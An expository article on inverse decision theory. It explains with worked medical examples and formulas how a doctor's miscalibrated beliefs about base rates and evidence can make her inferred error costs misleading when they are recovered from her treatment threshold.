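# Separating an Expert's Beliefs from Their Costs When Inferring a Decision Threshold

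## The expert's threshold and what it depends on

A decision threshold is the probability at which a person choosing between two actions switches from one to the other. Doctors deciding whether to treat, courts deciding whether to convict, and banks deciding whether to block a card payment all have to act before they know the truth. How sure they want to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extreme examples. Clinicians may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy on a patient with a suspicious lung lesion.

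An analyst who watches such decisions can try to infer the expert's costs from the point where the expert switches from one choice to the other. But that point also depends on how probable the expert thinks the condition is, which the analyst does not see either. A doctor who treats very readily may dread missing a case, or may overestimate how likely each patient is to be ill.

### An emergency doctor and a heart attack

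An emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) use this case to set out the theory in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. The numbers used here are invented. The base rate, which is the share of incoming patients who are having a heart attack, is 10%. Treating a patient who is not having a heart attack is a false positive, and failing to treat a patient who is having one is a false negative.

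Suppose the doctor considers a missed attack four times as bad as needless treatment, so the cost ratio is 4. If the two costs are scaled to sum to 1, needless treatment has a cost of 0.2 and a missed attack has a cost of 0.8. The cost parameter, c, is the cost of the false positive on this scale, which here is 0.2. The cost ratio is (1 − c)/c. A doctor who minded needless treatment more would have a higher c. The costs can include things other than money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a paper on machine classifiers, counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs.

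Each patient also has two probabilities, which are easy to confuse. The true probability, q, is the frequency of heart attacks among patients with the same recorded features, such as age, blood pressure and the result of a heart tracing. It might be 2% for one kind of patient and 60% for another, and its average over all patients is the base rate. The belief, b, is the probability the doctor assigns to this patient having a heart attack. It can differ from q if, for example, the doctor misjudges how strongly a symptom indicates a heart attack, or still assumes the mix of patients seen at a former hospital.

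A doctor is calibrated if the probabilities she states match the observed frequencies. For example, 20% of the patients she gives a 20% chance of an attack are having one. Calibration is weaker than having b equal to q for every patient. A doctor who gave every patient in this emergency room a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but her probabilities would not help to tell patients apart.

### The threshold rule

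Take a patient to whom the doctor assigns the belief b. If the doctor treats, the only possible mistake is needless treatment. It has probability 1 − b in the doctor's eyes and costs c, so the expected cost of treating is c(1 − b). If the doctor does not treat, the only possible mistake is a missed attack, with probability b and cost 1 − c, and the expected cost is (1 − c)b. Treating is at least as good when

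c(1 − b) ≤ (1 − c)b.

Expanding both sides gives a −cb term on each, which cancels and leaves c ≤ b. The rule is therefore to treat if b is at least c, so the doctor in the example should treat when b is 20% or higher.

Counting outcomes for 100 patients who each have a 20% chance of a heart attack confirms the threshold. Treating everyone means 80 needless treatments at 0.2 each, a total of 16. Treating no one means 20 missed attacks at 0.8 each, also a total of 16. The doctor is therefore indifferent at the threshold, even though four in five of these patients are not having a heart attack. It can be rational to act on the less likely possibility, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

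The same rule can be written in odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. The doctor treats when b/(1 − b) is at least c/(1 − c), and c/(1 − c) equals one divided by the cost ratio. With a cost ratio of 4, the doctor treats when the odds are at least 0.25, or one to four, which corresponds to a probability of 20%.

Odds also show the role of the base rate. Before the doctor learns anything about a new patient, the odds of an attack are one to nine. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more often it turns up in patients with an attack than in patients without one. To raise these odds to one to four, the evidence must multiply them by 2.25. That factor depends on both the doctor's starting odds and the doctor's costs. If the doctor wrongly thought that 20% of arrivals were having an attack, the starting odds would already be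 one to four, and the required factor would be only 1.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used for decades, is their standard model of how people judge whether a faint signal is present. In this model, the observer says "yes" once the evidence passes a criterion. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes that criterion as a single quantity that combines the observer's prior beliefs with a cost function.

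### Why four costs reduce to one

The derivation above put the cost of a correct decision at zero. That looks like a cheat, since treating a real heart attack is expensive and the patient may still fare badly. A full account has four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. Say that leaving a healthy patient alone costs 0, treating a healthy patient 10, treating a real attack 30 and missing one 70. What matters for the decision is how much worse the mistake is than the correct choice for the same kind of patient. For healthy patients the difference is 10 − 0 = 10, for patients with an attack it is 70 − 30 = 40, and

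c = 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that this works for any four costs, provided each mistake costs more than the matching correct decision. (If just one of those two conditions fails, Elkan points out, the best policy is to treat everyone or to treat no one.)

The threshold depends only on the differences in cost between treating and not treating, because the doctor's choice cannot alter whether the patient is having a heart attack. Adding 1,000 to the cost of both heart-attack outcomes, treated and missed, leaves the differences at 10 and 40 and the threshold at 20%. Multiplying all four costs by the same positive number changes only the unit, so the threshold again stays the same. An analyst who recovers c perfectly therefore learns how the harm of missing a heart attack compares with the harm of treating unnecessarily, but not how terrible the doctor thinks heart attacks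 are.

Physicians call the same result the treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their formula for the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. B/H is the cost ratio, and when it is 4, the threshold is again 0.2.

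Djulbegovic and colleagues add a condition not stated in the short derivation, which is that the costs must not change with the probability. The costs do change when the definition of the disease includes the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that the model's thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from those that doctors use in practice. The explanations they consider include departures from expected utility, use of the model where it does not apply, and neglect of the decision-maker's own values. Doctors whose probability estimates were inaccurate would produce a similar gap.

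### Working backwards from decisions to costs

In inverse decision theory, an analyst applies the threshold rule in reverse, using known decisions and probabilities to find the costs that would make those decisions optimal. Laidlaw and Russell credit the idea to Kalatu Davies's 2005 doctoral thesis at Rice University and to *Inverse decision theory* (2006), by Swartz, Cox and colleagues, a group of statisticians and clinicians in Houston that included Davies. The group started from the problem that researchers can estimate from data how often a medical test errs, but struggle to write down losses that combine patients' health with money. Where a widely accepted procedure exists, researchers can instead ask which losses would make it optimal.

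Their case was screening for precancerous lesions of the cervix. The standard of care was a Pap smear, then, after a positive result, an examination of the cervix under magnification (colposcopy), then a biopsy, and treatment only if the biopsy was positive too. In an early version presented at a conference, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) assumed that this sequence was optimal, took the tests' error rates from the literature and a sample of 624 women, and solved backwards for bounds on the costs. For instance, treating straight after a positive colposcopy would beat the standard of care if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the extra cost of a biopsy. Anyone who takes the standard of care to be optimal must therefore put that loss at 1.4 times that cost or more.

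The 2006 paper reported evidence in favour of the standard of care. Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007), in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, concluded that the standard of care was probably not optimal and that requiring a confirmatory biopsy after every positive Pap smear was better. They also distinguished two uses of the method. If the procedure is optimal, the analyst learns something about the losses; otherwise, the analyst learns which losses would have justified it and can judge whether any of them are reasonable. The inferred losses describe what someone actually wants only in the first case, and the analyst cannot tell from the decisions alone which case applies.

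In all of this work, the analysts supplied the probabilities. This is right for evaluating a procedure, which has no beliefs of its own, but it is a substantial assumption when the aim is to learn what a particular person values.

Laidlaw and Russell consider a single decision-maker whose choices the analyst observes one at a time. They want to infer the cost parameter c itself, partly to check whether doctors' behaviour fits the guidelines on how to trade one kind of error against the other. Their analyst has a record of each patient's features and the doctor's decision, and knows the true distribution of cases, so the analyst can compute q for every patient. When the patients are ordered by q, the decisions change from "no" to "yes" at the observed threshold, t. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor also knows the true distribution, so the doctor's belief b equals q for every patient.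 The doctor therefore treats exactly when q is at least c, which means that t = c and the analyst can infer c from the observed threshold.

Under these assumptions, the method needs little data if some cases are close calls. Suppose at least 2% of patients have a true probability within two percentage points above the threshold, and at least another 2% within two points below it. By Laidlaw and Russell's theorem, 185 decisions are then enough to estimate c to within two points with 95% confidence. If every case were clear-cut, no number of decisions would be enough. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, however they weighed public health against personal freedom, so that decision gives no information about c.

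### Where the belief enters

The 185 decisions locate only t. The equation t = c depends on the doctor's beliefs being accurate, an assumption the data do not test. One doctor might have accurate beliefs and c = 0.2. Another might consider the two mistakes equally bad, so that c = 0.5, but overestimate the risk by assigning every patient odds four times the true odds.

| True probability (q) | First doctor's belief | Second doctor's belief | What both doctors do |
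|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% | Do not treat |
| 10% | 10% | 31% | Do not treat |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | Treat |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | Treat |

The two doctors would make the same decision for every possible patient. Both have an observed threshold of 20%, so an analyst who assumes the doctors' beliefs are accurate will conclude, wrongly in the second doctor's case, that both consider a missed attack four times as bad as needless treatment.

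Econometricians call a quantity identified if the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the dictionary entry *identification*, define this through observational equivalence: two accounts of the world are equivalent if they imply the same distribution of data, and a quantity is identifiable if all equivalent accounts give it the same value. The two doctors are equivalent, so t is identified as long as there are patients near the switch, because both doctors have the same t, but c is not identified, because theirs differ. Data from a million more patients would sharpen the estimate of t but would not help determine whether c is 0.2 or 0.5.

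The difficulty is not special to medicine. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, describes it as the normal condition of economic research on choice: the choices that researchers observe may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so researchers commonly assume the expectations. Laidlaw and Russell concede that their assumption of a known distribution rarely holds in practice, and they refer to the many statistical methods for estimating a distribution from samples. Those methods help the analyst, who can get closer to q with better records. They do nothing to bring the doctor's b closer to q. (The paper does allow for doctors who neglect some of the patient's features, a special kind of wrong belief.)

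The problem is easy when the decision-maker is a machine classifier, as in a case Elkan describes. Some simple classifiers rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, so he advises finding by experiment the cut-off on the classifier's own scale that matches the intended cut-off in true probability. This works because the engineer knows the costs and can see the classifier's estimates. An analyst watching a doctor usually knows neither the doctor's costs nor the doctor's estimates. The analyst measures one number, t, but has two unknowns: the doctor's cost parameter, c, and how the doctor's beliefs differ from the true probabilities. Determining c from t therefore requires further assumptions or data.

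## How a wrong belief changes the cost that is inferred

Suppose the doctor's belief b about a patient depends only on the true probability q and rises with it, so that b = g(q), where g is a continuous, increasing function. For a doctor with accurate beliefs, g(q) = q. For the doctor who gives every patient four times the true odds, g turns 20% into 50% and 50% into 80%.

The doctor treats when g(q) is at least c. Because g increases, all patients above a certain true probability meet this condition and none below it do. The decisions switch at the t that solves

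g(t) = c.

An analyst who assumes the doctor's beliefs are accurate substitutes t for g(t) and reports t as the cost parameter. The error in the reported c is therefore the error in the doctor's belief about a borderline patient. The analyst would recover c even if the doctor was badly wrong about patients at 2% and 90%, as long as she was right about patients at t. A doctor who is right about most patients can still mislead the analyst if her few errors are near the threshold.

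For any t and any c between 0 and 1, there is a g that satisfies g(t) = c. One such g multiplies all the odds by a constant. If the observed threshold is 20%, someone can still claim that c is 0.9, so that needless treatment is nine times as bad as a missed attack, by assuming that the doctor's odds are 36 times too high. Such a doctor would give a patient with a 2% risk a 42% chance of a heart attack, which is hard to believe, but nothing in her decisions rules it out. The analyst has to judge which errors are believable, and it helps to know how much each kind of error changes the inferred cost.

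### A wrong base rate

Take a doctor who weighs every symptom and test result correctly but starts from the wrong base rate. By Bayes' rule, the true odds for a patient are the true prior odds (the odds before any evidence about that patient) multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The doctor's odds are her believed prior odds multiplied by the same strength. Dividing her odds by the true odds cancels the evidence, so the odds distortion is the same for every patient:

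k = believed prior odds / true prior odds.

She treats when k times the true odds reaches c/(1 − c), which puts the observed threshold at

t/(1 − t) = [c/(1 − c)] / k.

Inverting both sides gives the result in terms of the cost ratio:

inferred cost ratio = k × true cost ratio.

In the emergency room of the earlier example, 10% of arrivals are having a heart attack, so the true prior odds are one to nine. A doctor who came from a hospital where the share was 20% and has not adjusted starts from odds of one to four, so her k is (1/4)/(1/9) = 2.25. If she considers a missed attack four times as bad as needless treatment, c/(1 − c) is 0.25, the odds of t are 0.25/2.25 = 1/9, and t is 10%. The analyst therefore infers a cost ratio of 9, when the true ratio is 4. A patient whose record contains no net evidence in either direction is borderline, because the doctor gives that patient the same 20%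 chance of a heart attack as any new arrival, which is just enough for her to treat.

Underestimating the base rate has the opposite effect. If the same doctor thought that only 5% of arrivals were having an attack, k would be 9/19, or about 0.47. She would not act until the true probability reached 35%, and the analyst would infer that her cost ratio was 1.9.

For rare conditions, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so k is close to the believed base rate divided by the true one. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand but a doctor thinks it affects one in a hundred, her k is about 10. Her inferred cost ratio is then about ten times too high, even though her belief is off by less than one percentage point.

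Overestimates of disease probability seem to be common. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) surveyed physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about four primary-care scenarios. One scenario described a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, no risk factors and a normal heart tracing. Every type of practitioner overestimated the probability of disease before and after testing. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul about six conditions. Their estimates were above the range supported by evidence for all six, and the largest overestimate was for cervical cancer before any test.

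If doctors act on numbers like these, an analyst who assumes their beliefs are accurate will overestimate how much they dread missing a disease. The surveys do not establish that doctors act on these numbers, since the percentage a doctor gives in a survey may differ from the confidence behind a real decision. They also do not show that the base rate is the only thing doctors get wrong. An inflated base rate would distort doctors' estimates after testing, but so would too much faith in the tests.

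### Beliefs that are too moderate or too extreme

A base-rate error multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Other errors squeeze beliefs together or pull them apart. People often overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (2025) describes this with a formula that it takes from Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*. The formula uses the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, and one way of writing it is

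logit b = α + γ logit q.

The number γ sets how strongly the belief responds to the true probability. Beliefs are too moderate when γ is below 1 and too extreme when it is above 1. The number α raises or lowers all beliefs. When γ = 1, the formula reduces to the base-rate case, and α is the logarithm of k.

At the threshold, b equals c and q equals t, so logit t = (logit c − α)/γ. The logit of c is minus the logarithm of the true cost ratio, and the logit of t is minus the logarithm of the inferred one. Substituting both and taking exponentials gives

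inferred cost ratio = (true cost ratio)^(1/γ) × exp(α/γ).

With α = 0 and γ = 0.5, the doctor's odds are the square root of the true odds. When a patient's true probability is 1%, she estimates about 9%, and when it is 90%, she estimates only 75%. If her cost ratio is 4, she treats once her own odds reach 1 to 4. The true odds are then 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%, so the analyst infers a cost ratio of 16.

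This error grows with the ratio. The analyst reads a ratio of 2 as 4 and a ratio of 10 as 100. A doctor who considers needless treatment four times as bad as a missed attack appears to consider it sixteen times as bad. The analyst infers the correct ratio only for a doctor with c = 0.5, because her belief is accurate at 50%. Beliefs that are too extreme have the reverse effect, so with γ = 2 the analyst reads a ratio of 4 as 2. The classifiers Elkan described err in this direction because their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

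The distortion has its fixed point, the probability that the doctor gets right, at 50% only because α is zero. If the fixed point is another probability p₀, then α = (1 − γ) logit p₀, and the analyst infers c correctly only when c equals p₀. When γ is below 1, the inferred c is on the same side of p₀ as the true c but further away.

This matters because a doctor may have moderate beliefs for an ordinary reason. Suppose she knows the base rate of 10% but gives the evidence too little weight, so that evidence that should multiply her odds by 9 multiplies them by only 3. Her γ is again 0.5, but her beliefs now bunch around 10% instead of 50%. She needs a factor of 2.25 to raise her odds from 1:9 to 1:4. Because she multiplies her odds by only the square root of the correct factor, the correct factor has to be 2.25², or about 5.1. The true probability is then 36%, and the analyst infers a cost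 ratio of 1.8.

So with γ = 0.5 and a true ratio of 4, the analyst may infer a ratio of 16 or 1.8, depending on which probability the doctor gets right. Knowing that people overestimate small probabilities is not enough to tell whether the inferred ratio is too high or too low. The analyst also has to know the probability below which this doctor overestimates, and whether her threshold is below it.

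The psychological evidence is of limited help in estimating γ. Zhang and Maloney found very similar patterns of distortion in decision-making, perception and movement, which suggests that the formula has the right general shape. But γ varies from person to person. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* (2021) describes an experiment in which most of the 22 participants had a γ below 1 and a few had a γ above 1. Its model predicts that γ falls as people become less certain of the frequency they are judging, so the same person could have different values for familiar and unfamiliar diseases. A γ taken from a laboratory task is therefore only a guess at the value for a particular doctor.

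The function g may describe how a person weights probabilities rather than what they believe. In prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk, people may know a small probability correctly and still give it too much weight when they choose. A doctor who knows a probability is 6% but overweights it can treat the same patients as one who believes it is 20%. Laidlaw and Russell assume that decision-makers minimise expected cost, and they leave such departures to later work.

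### Different doctors with the same threshold

The formulas can be used to construct doctors who disagree about the costs but make the same decisions. Each doctor in the table works in the emergency room with a base rate of 10% and treats exactly those patients whose true probability is 10% or more. An analyst who assumes the doctors' beliefs are accurate infers a cost ratio of 9 for each of them.

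| What the doctor gets wrong | Belief about a patient with q = 10% | Cost parameter (c) | True cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0.10 | 9 |
| Thinks the base rate is 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 19 |
| Thinks the base rate is 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 4 |
| Thinks the base rate is 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Has beliefs that are too moderate (α = 0, γ = 0.5) | 25% | 0.25 | 3 |
| Has beliefs that are too extreme (α = 0, γ = 2) | 1.2% | 0.012 | 81 |

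The second and third columns match because the patient with q = 10% is the borderline case, where the belief equals c. One of these doctors considers the two mistakes equally bad, and another considers a missed attack 81 times as bad as needless treatment. In the four rows that involve only a base rate, the decisions fix the product of k and the true cost ratio at 9, so any pair of values with that product is consistent with the decisions.

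### The same confusion in signal detection theory

Psychologists meet the problem in the criterion of signal detection theory. In the textbook version, each case produces a number x that measures the evidence for the condition. Among healthy patients x follows a bell-shaped curve, and among patients with the condition it follows a curve of the same width centred at a higher value. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. If zero marks the midpoint between the centres, then the criterion that maximises the expected reward is, as Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, set out,

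x* = [ln(prior odds against the condition) + ln Q] / d′.

Here Q is the observer's gain from being right instead of wrong about a case without the condition, divided by the corresponding gain for a case with it. In the terms of the threshold rule, Q is c/(1 − c), or one divided by the cost ratio.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so the observer should say "yes" when the evidence is at least (prior odds against) × Q times as likely with the condition as without it. For the emergency doctor with a cost ratio of 4, this factor is 9 × 1/4 = 2.25. If she wrongly thinks the base rate is 20%, it falls to 4 × 1/4 = 1. A colleague with accurate beliefs and a cost ratio of 9 also has a factor of 9 × 1/9 = 1. Both doctors put the criterion at the midpoint, so its position can't be used to distinguish them.

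Maniscalco and colleagues give an example in which the two factors favour opposite answers. The condition is twice as common as its absence, which favours "yes", but being right about its absence is worth three times as much as being right about its presence. The product is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, so the observer should lean towards "no". An observer who thought both states equally common and had a Q of 1.5 would use the same criterion. The benchmark for animals' choices in *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) likewise multiplies the frequency of each category by the probability of a reward.

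In a laboratory, the researcher sets the frequencies and rewards and can therefore calculate the best criterion, but the observer has to work from estimates. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (2015) makes this explicit and includes the similarity of the two distributions among the things an observer must estimate. A wrong belief about that similarity can also distort the inferred cost. In the model, the logarithm of the strength of the evidence is d′ times x, so a doctor who thinks that a heart tracing separates sick from healthy patients half as well as it does will halve that logarithm for every patient. She is then in the same position as the doctor who credits only the square root of the evidence, whose cost ratio of 4 the analyst reads as 1.8.

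Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, use the same equation to work out which values are implicit in a scientific convention. Many fields accept a finding at the 0.05 significance level, which allows a false positive in 5% of the cases where there is nothing to find. For a test with a d′ of 2, this cut-off is optimal only if the odds against the hypothesis, multiplied by the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, equal 3.63. If true and false hypotheses are equally common, the convention makes sense for someone who considers false positives 3.63 times as bad as false negatives. But if false hypotheses outnumber true ones ten to one, it makes sense for someone who considers false negatives almost three times as bad as false positives. Kaivanto and Steel note that these values would justify the convention if one accepted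 them, but need not be anyone's motive for adopting it.

Their tuberculosis example shows how large the effect can be. It uses a cost ratio of 400, implied by a 1971 estimate, and a test with a d′ of 1. At the American prevalence of 0.05%, the best cut-off gives a positive result for 1.6% of healthy people. At the 0.87% prevalence that researchers found in Lusaka province, Zambia, in 2009, the best cut-off gives a positive result for 78% of them. Suppose a doctor moves from the United States to Lusaka and keeps her old cut-off because she does not know that the disease is much more common there. Her k is about 0.057. An analyst who assumes that she knows the local prevalence will infer a cost ratio of about 23 instead of 400.

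Tuberculosis was 15 times as frequent in Rio de Janeiro's state prisons as in the state's general population, and Kaivanto and Steel write that testing such a group with the general cut-off can be interpreted as placing a lower value on its members' lives. That interpretation holds if whoever chose the cut-off knew the rate in prisons. But someone who cared equally about prisoners and thought their risk was the same as the general population's would have chosen the same cut-off. Only the first person's values are at fault, although the decision may be just as harmful in either case.

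They also say that base rates affect the threshold much more than costs do. In the equation, doubling the odds has the same effect as doubling Q, so base rates must matter more because of how widely they vary in practice. Rare conditions differ in frequency by factors of ten or a hundred, and a doctor who confuses one setting with another can be wrong about the base rate by as much.

### Why a steady distortion leaves no trace

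When b = g(q) and g is increasing, the doctor treats everyone above t and no one below it. Even if her beliefs are mistaken, she treats like cases alike and never refuses a patient at higher risk than one she has treated, so an analyst can't detect the mistake by looking for inconsistent decisions. The method of Laidlaw and Russell accepts any threshold consistent with the observed decisions, and there always is one. An analyst who estimates the threshold from half of the records will predict her decisions in the other half, with errors only for patients very near t.

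A doctor with accurate beliefs and c = t would have made the same decisions, so any test that uses only the decisions and the true probabilities gives both doctors the same result. Following up to learn which patients were having a heart attack does not help, because outcomes provide information about q, which the method already takes as known. A good fit is therefore evidence that the doctor has a threshold, but not that her beliefs are accurate.

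Knowing that the doctor does her job well would not help much either. Laidlaw and Russell considered assuming only that her decisions cost little more than the best possible ones, but rejected this assumption because it leaves c undetermined even with unlimited data.

Researchers who study perception face a similar difficulty, because they often cannot observe the scale on which a person compares evidence with a criterion. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* (2023) calls this the "indeterminate mapping" problem. The experimenter controls the contrast of an image, for example, but the observer decides using an internal quantity that may be a distorted version of that contrast. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2011) makes a similar point about earlier work in which monkeys chose between answers with unequal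 rewards. Signal detection theory attributes their preference for the answer with the larger reward to a shift in the criterion, but an opposite shift in the evidence would have the same effect. In the doctor's case, the criterion corresponds to the cost and the evidence to the belief.

### When "yes" and "no" overlap

Real records seldom show a clean switch. Suppose that 100 patients have a recorded true probability of 20% and that the doctor treats 50 of them. If c is fixed and she makes no slips, her belief cannot be a function of q alone. Wrong beliefs are one possible explanation. For example, half of these patients may be sweating, and she may think that sweating patients have a 30% chance of an attack and the others 10%, when in fact sweating makes no difference given the rest of the record. With a c of 0.2, she would treat the 50 who sweat.

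But sweating may really be informative, and the hospital may not record it, which makes it private information that the doctor has and the analyst lacks. For example, 15 of the 50 sweating patients might be having an attack, compared with 5 of the other 50. The average is still 20%, and the doctor is right about both groups. Or she may have no view about sweating and make random mistakes because she is rushed or tired. Or her threshold may vary without any mistake on her part, because a full ward makes needless treatment more costly. If her c is 0.1 on half of the days and 0.3 on the other half, she treats a patient at 20% only on the days when it is 0.1.

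Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, prove a result that applies equally to these explanations. If an expert says "yes" at least as often when the true probability q is higher, that expert can be represented in exactly one way as a person who draws a random threshold for each case and applies it faithfully. The share of "yes" decisions at a given q is the probability that the threshold is at or below q.

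Slips fit this description if the random threshold is sometimes 0% or 100%. For example, an expert with a threshold of 20% who reverses a quarter of her decisions says "yes" to 25% of the cases below 20% and to 75% of those above it. Someone who uses a threshold of 0% a quarter of the time, 20% half of the time and 100% the remaining quarter says "yes" at the same rates. A group of doctors with different thresholds also fits, because the group can be treated as one doctor whose threshold varies as theirs do. An expert with missing or additional information fits too, if she still says "yes" more often as q rises.

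Robertson and colleagues describe all these experts as having "uncertain preferences". The term suits their purpose, which is to find an expert's threshold quickly by choosing which cases to show next, but it can mislead an analyst who wants to know the costs. The theorem shows that a varying threshold can reproduce the decisions, but it doesn't show that the expert's preferences vary. A doctor with fixed costs and erratic beliefs has the same representation as one with accurate beliefs and changing costs.

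Simulations by Robertson and colleagues show that belief errors can easily be mistaken for a varying threshold. In one, the expert estimated the true probability with randomly altered weights on the features of each case. The rate of "yes" still rose with the true probability, as the representation requires. In another, based on 569 records from a breast-cancer dataset, simulated experts looked at only 15 of the 30 features. With 15 decisions, the new method missed the target threshold by 0.063 on average, against 0.176 for the older method, which does not choose its cases. The target was the threshold the older method found in the whole training set, so the experiment measures how fast each method approaches an observed threshold. It could not have revealed a gap between that threshold and the expert's cost parameter. Robertson and colleagues tested no human experts, which they name as the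 main limitation.

Private information can also move the threshold that the analyst observes, even when the doctor's beliefs are correct. For example, among patients with a recorded probability of 25%, one in ten might have an alarming sign that the records omit. The risk is 70% with the sign and 20% without it, which averages to 25%. A doctor with c = 0.2 treats all of these patients, but if the recorded probability were slightly lower, the nine in ten without the sign would fall below her threshold. The analyst sees most decisions switch at 25% and infers a cost ratio of 3, although the true ratio is 4.

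Clear-cut cases can help separate slips from the other explanations. A doctor who reversed a quarter of her decisions regardless of the case would send home a quarter of the patients who were almost certainly having a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell consider that unrealistic for an emergency doctor, and an analyst can check the records for it. Moderate belief errors, modest private information and small changes in the threshold matter less as q approaches 0 or 1, so disagreement that persists there points to slips.

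A hospital cannot tell from the rate of "yes" among the borderline patients whether a sign is real or imaginary, but it can tell from the patients' outcomes if it learns them for untreated patients as well. In the example with 100 patients, if the sign is real, there are 15 attacks among those the doctor treated and 5 among those she did not. If it is imaginary, there are about 10 in each group. Such records can sometimes also show misranking, where a doctor treats a lower-risk group and refuses to treat a higher-risk one although the costs are the same.

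## Assuming that the expert's beliefs are accurate, or wrong in a known way

The least demanding way to recover the cost parameter is to assume a belief model, which specifies how the doctor's belief depends on the features of a case. This requires no data beyond the decisions and the true probabilities. If the analyst knows the function g that turns the true probability into the doctor's belief, the equation g(t) = c gives the cost. The doctor who still assumes the base rate of her former hospital has odds that are 2.25 times too high, so the analyst divides the inferred cost ratio of 9 by 2.25 to get the true ratio of 4.

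Analysts more often assume that the doctor's beliefs are accurate, which can mean several things.

### Four meanings of "accurate beliefs"

Someone who calls a doctor's beliefs accurate may be making any of these claims:

- She knows the base rate.
- She is calibrated, so the probabilities she states match the observed frequencies.
- She uses all the recorded features, so her belief draws on everything from which the analyst calculates q.
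- She weighs the features correctly, multiplying her odds by the right factor for each piece of evidence.

The inference requires b = q, at least for patients near the threshold. A doctor meets this condition if she knows the base rate, uses every recorded feature and weighs them all correctly, because Bayes' rule then gives her the same probability as the analyst. She is also then calibrated. No single claim on the list is enough by itself. A cost ratio of 4 looked like 1.8 for the doctor who knew the base rate but gave the evidence too little weight, and like 9 for the doctor who weighed the evidence correctly but started from the wrong base rate.

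Even a calibrated doctor can mislead the analyst. The table describes 1,000 invented patients and a doctor who reads the heart tracing but ignores age.

| Tracing | Age | Patients | Heart attacks | True probability (q) | Doctor's belief (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Under 60 | 350 | 7 | 2% | 4% |
| Normal | 60 or over | 350 | 21 | 6% | 4% |
| Abnormal | Under 60 | 225 | 27 | 12% | 24% |
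| Abnormal | 60 or over | 75 | 45 | 60% | 24% |

Of the 300 patients with an abnormal tracing, 72 (24%) are having an attack, as are 28 (4%) of the 700 with a normal tracing. The doctor is therefore calibrated, and her beliefs average 10%, the correct base rate. With c = 0.2, she treats everyone with an abnormal tracing and nobody else. On the analyst's scale, her decisions switch somewhere between 6% and 12%, so the analyst infers a cost ratio between about 7 and 16, when the true ratio is 4. She never treats a lower-risk group while refusing a higher-risk one, so the analyst cannot detect the error from her decisions. Her decisions show only that her c is above 4% and no higher than 24%.

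Calibration is enough to ensure that b = q if the doctor never gives the same belief to two patients with different true probabilities. Everyone to whom she gives 24% then has the same true probability, and calibration means that this probability must be 24%. The condition holds whenever b is an increasing function of q.

### A doctor who ignores a test result

Laidlaw and Russell show how to recover c even when the doctor neglects some features, provided the analyst knows which ones. They describe the doctor by the set of decision rules she considers. For a doctor who uses only blood pressure and heart rate, the set contains every rule based on those two measurements. They assume that she picks the rule in the set with the lowest expected cost, given her c.

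The analyst then works out an induced probability for each patient. For every possible value of c, the analyst finds the best rule in the set and notes whether this patient would be treated under it. When c is near 0, needless treatment has almost no cost, and the best rule is to treat nearly everyone. As c rises, the best rule eventually excludes the patient, and the value of c at which this happens is the patient's induced probability. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the doctor treats patients whose induced probability is above her own c and doesn't treat those below it. The analyst can therefore order patients by induced probability instead of q and read c off the point where her decisions switch.

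The proof requires that raising c never adds a patient to those treated under the best rule. Sets of rules based on a fixed list of features meet this requirement. For them, the induced probability is the frequency of the condition among patients with the same values of those features, which is 4% or 24% in the table above. The method needs no more decisions than it does for a doctor with accurate beliefs, as long as just as many patients lie close to the threshold on the new scale.

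For example, a doctor with c = 0.2 might ignore a blood test. The test is positive in 80% of patients with a heart attack and in 20% of those without, whatever their other features. A positive result should therefore multiply the odds of a heart attack by 4, and a negative one should divide them by 4.

| Induced probability (without the test) | q if the test is positive | q if the test is negative | What the doctor does |
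|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% | Does not treat |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% | Does not treat |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% | Treats |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | Treats |

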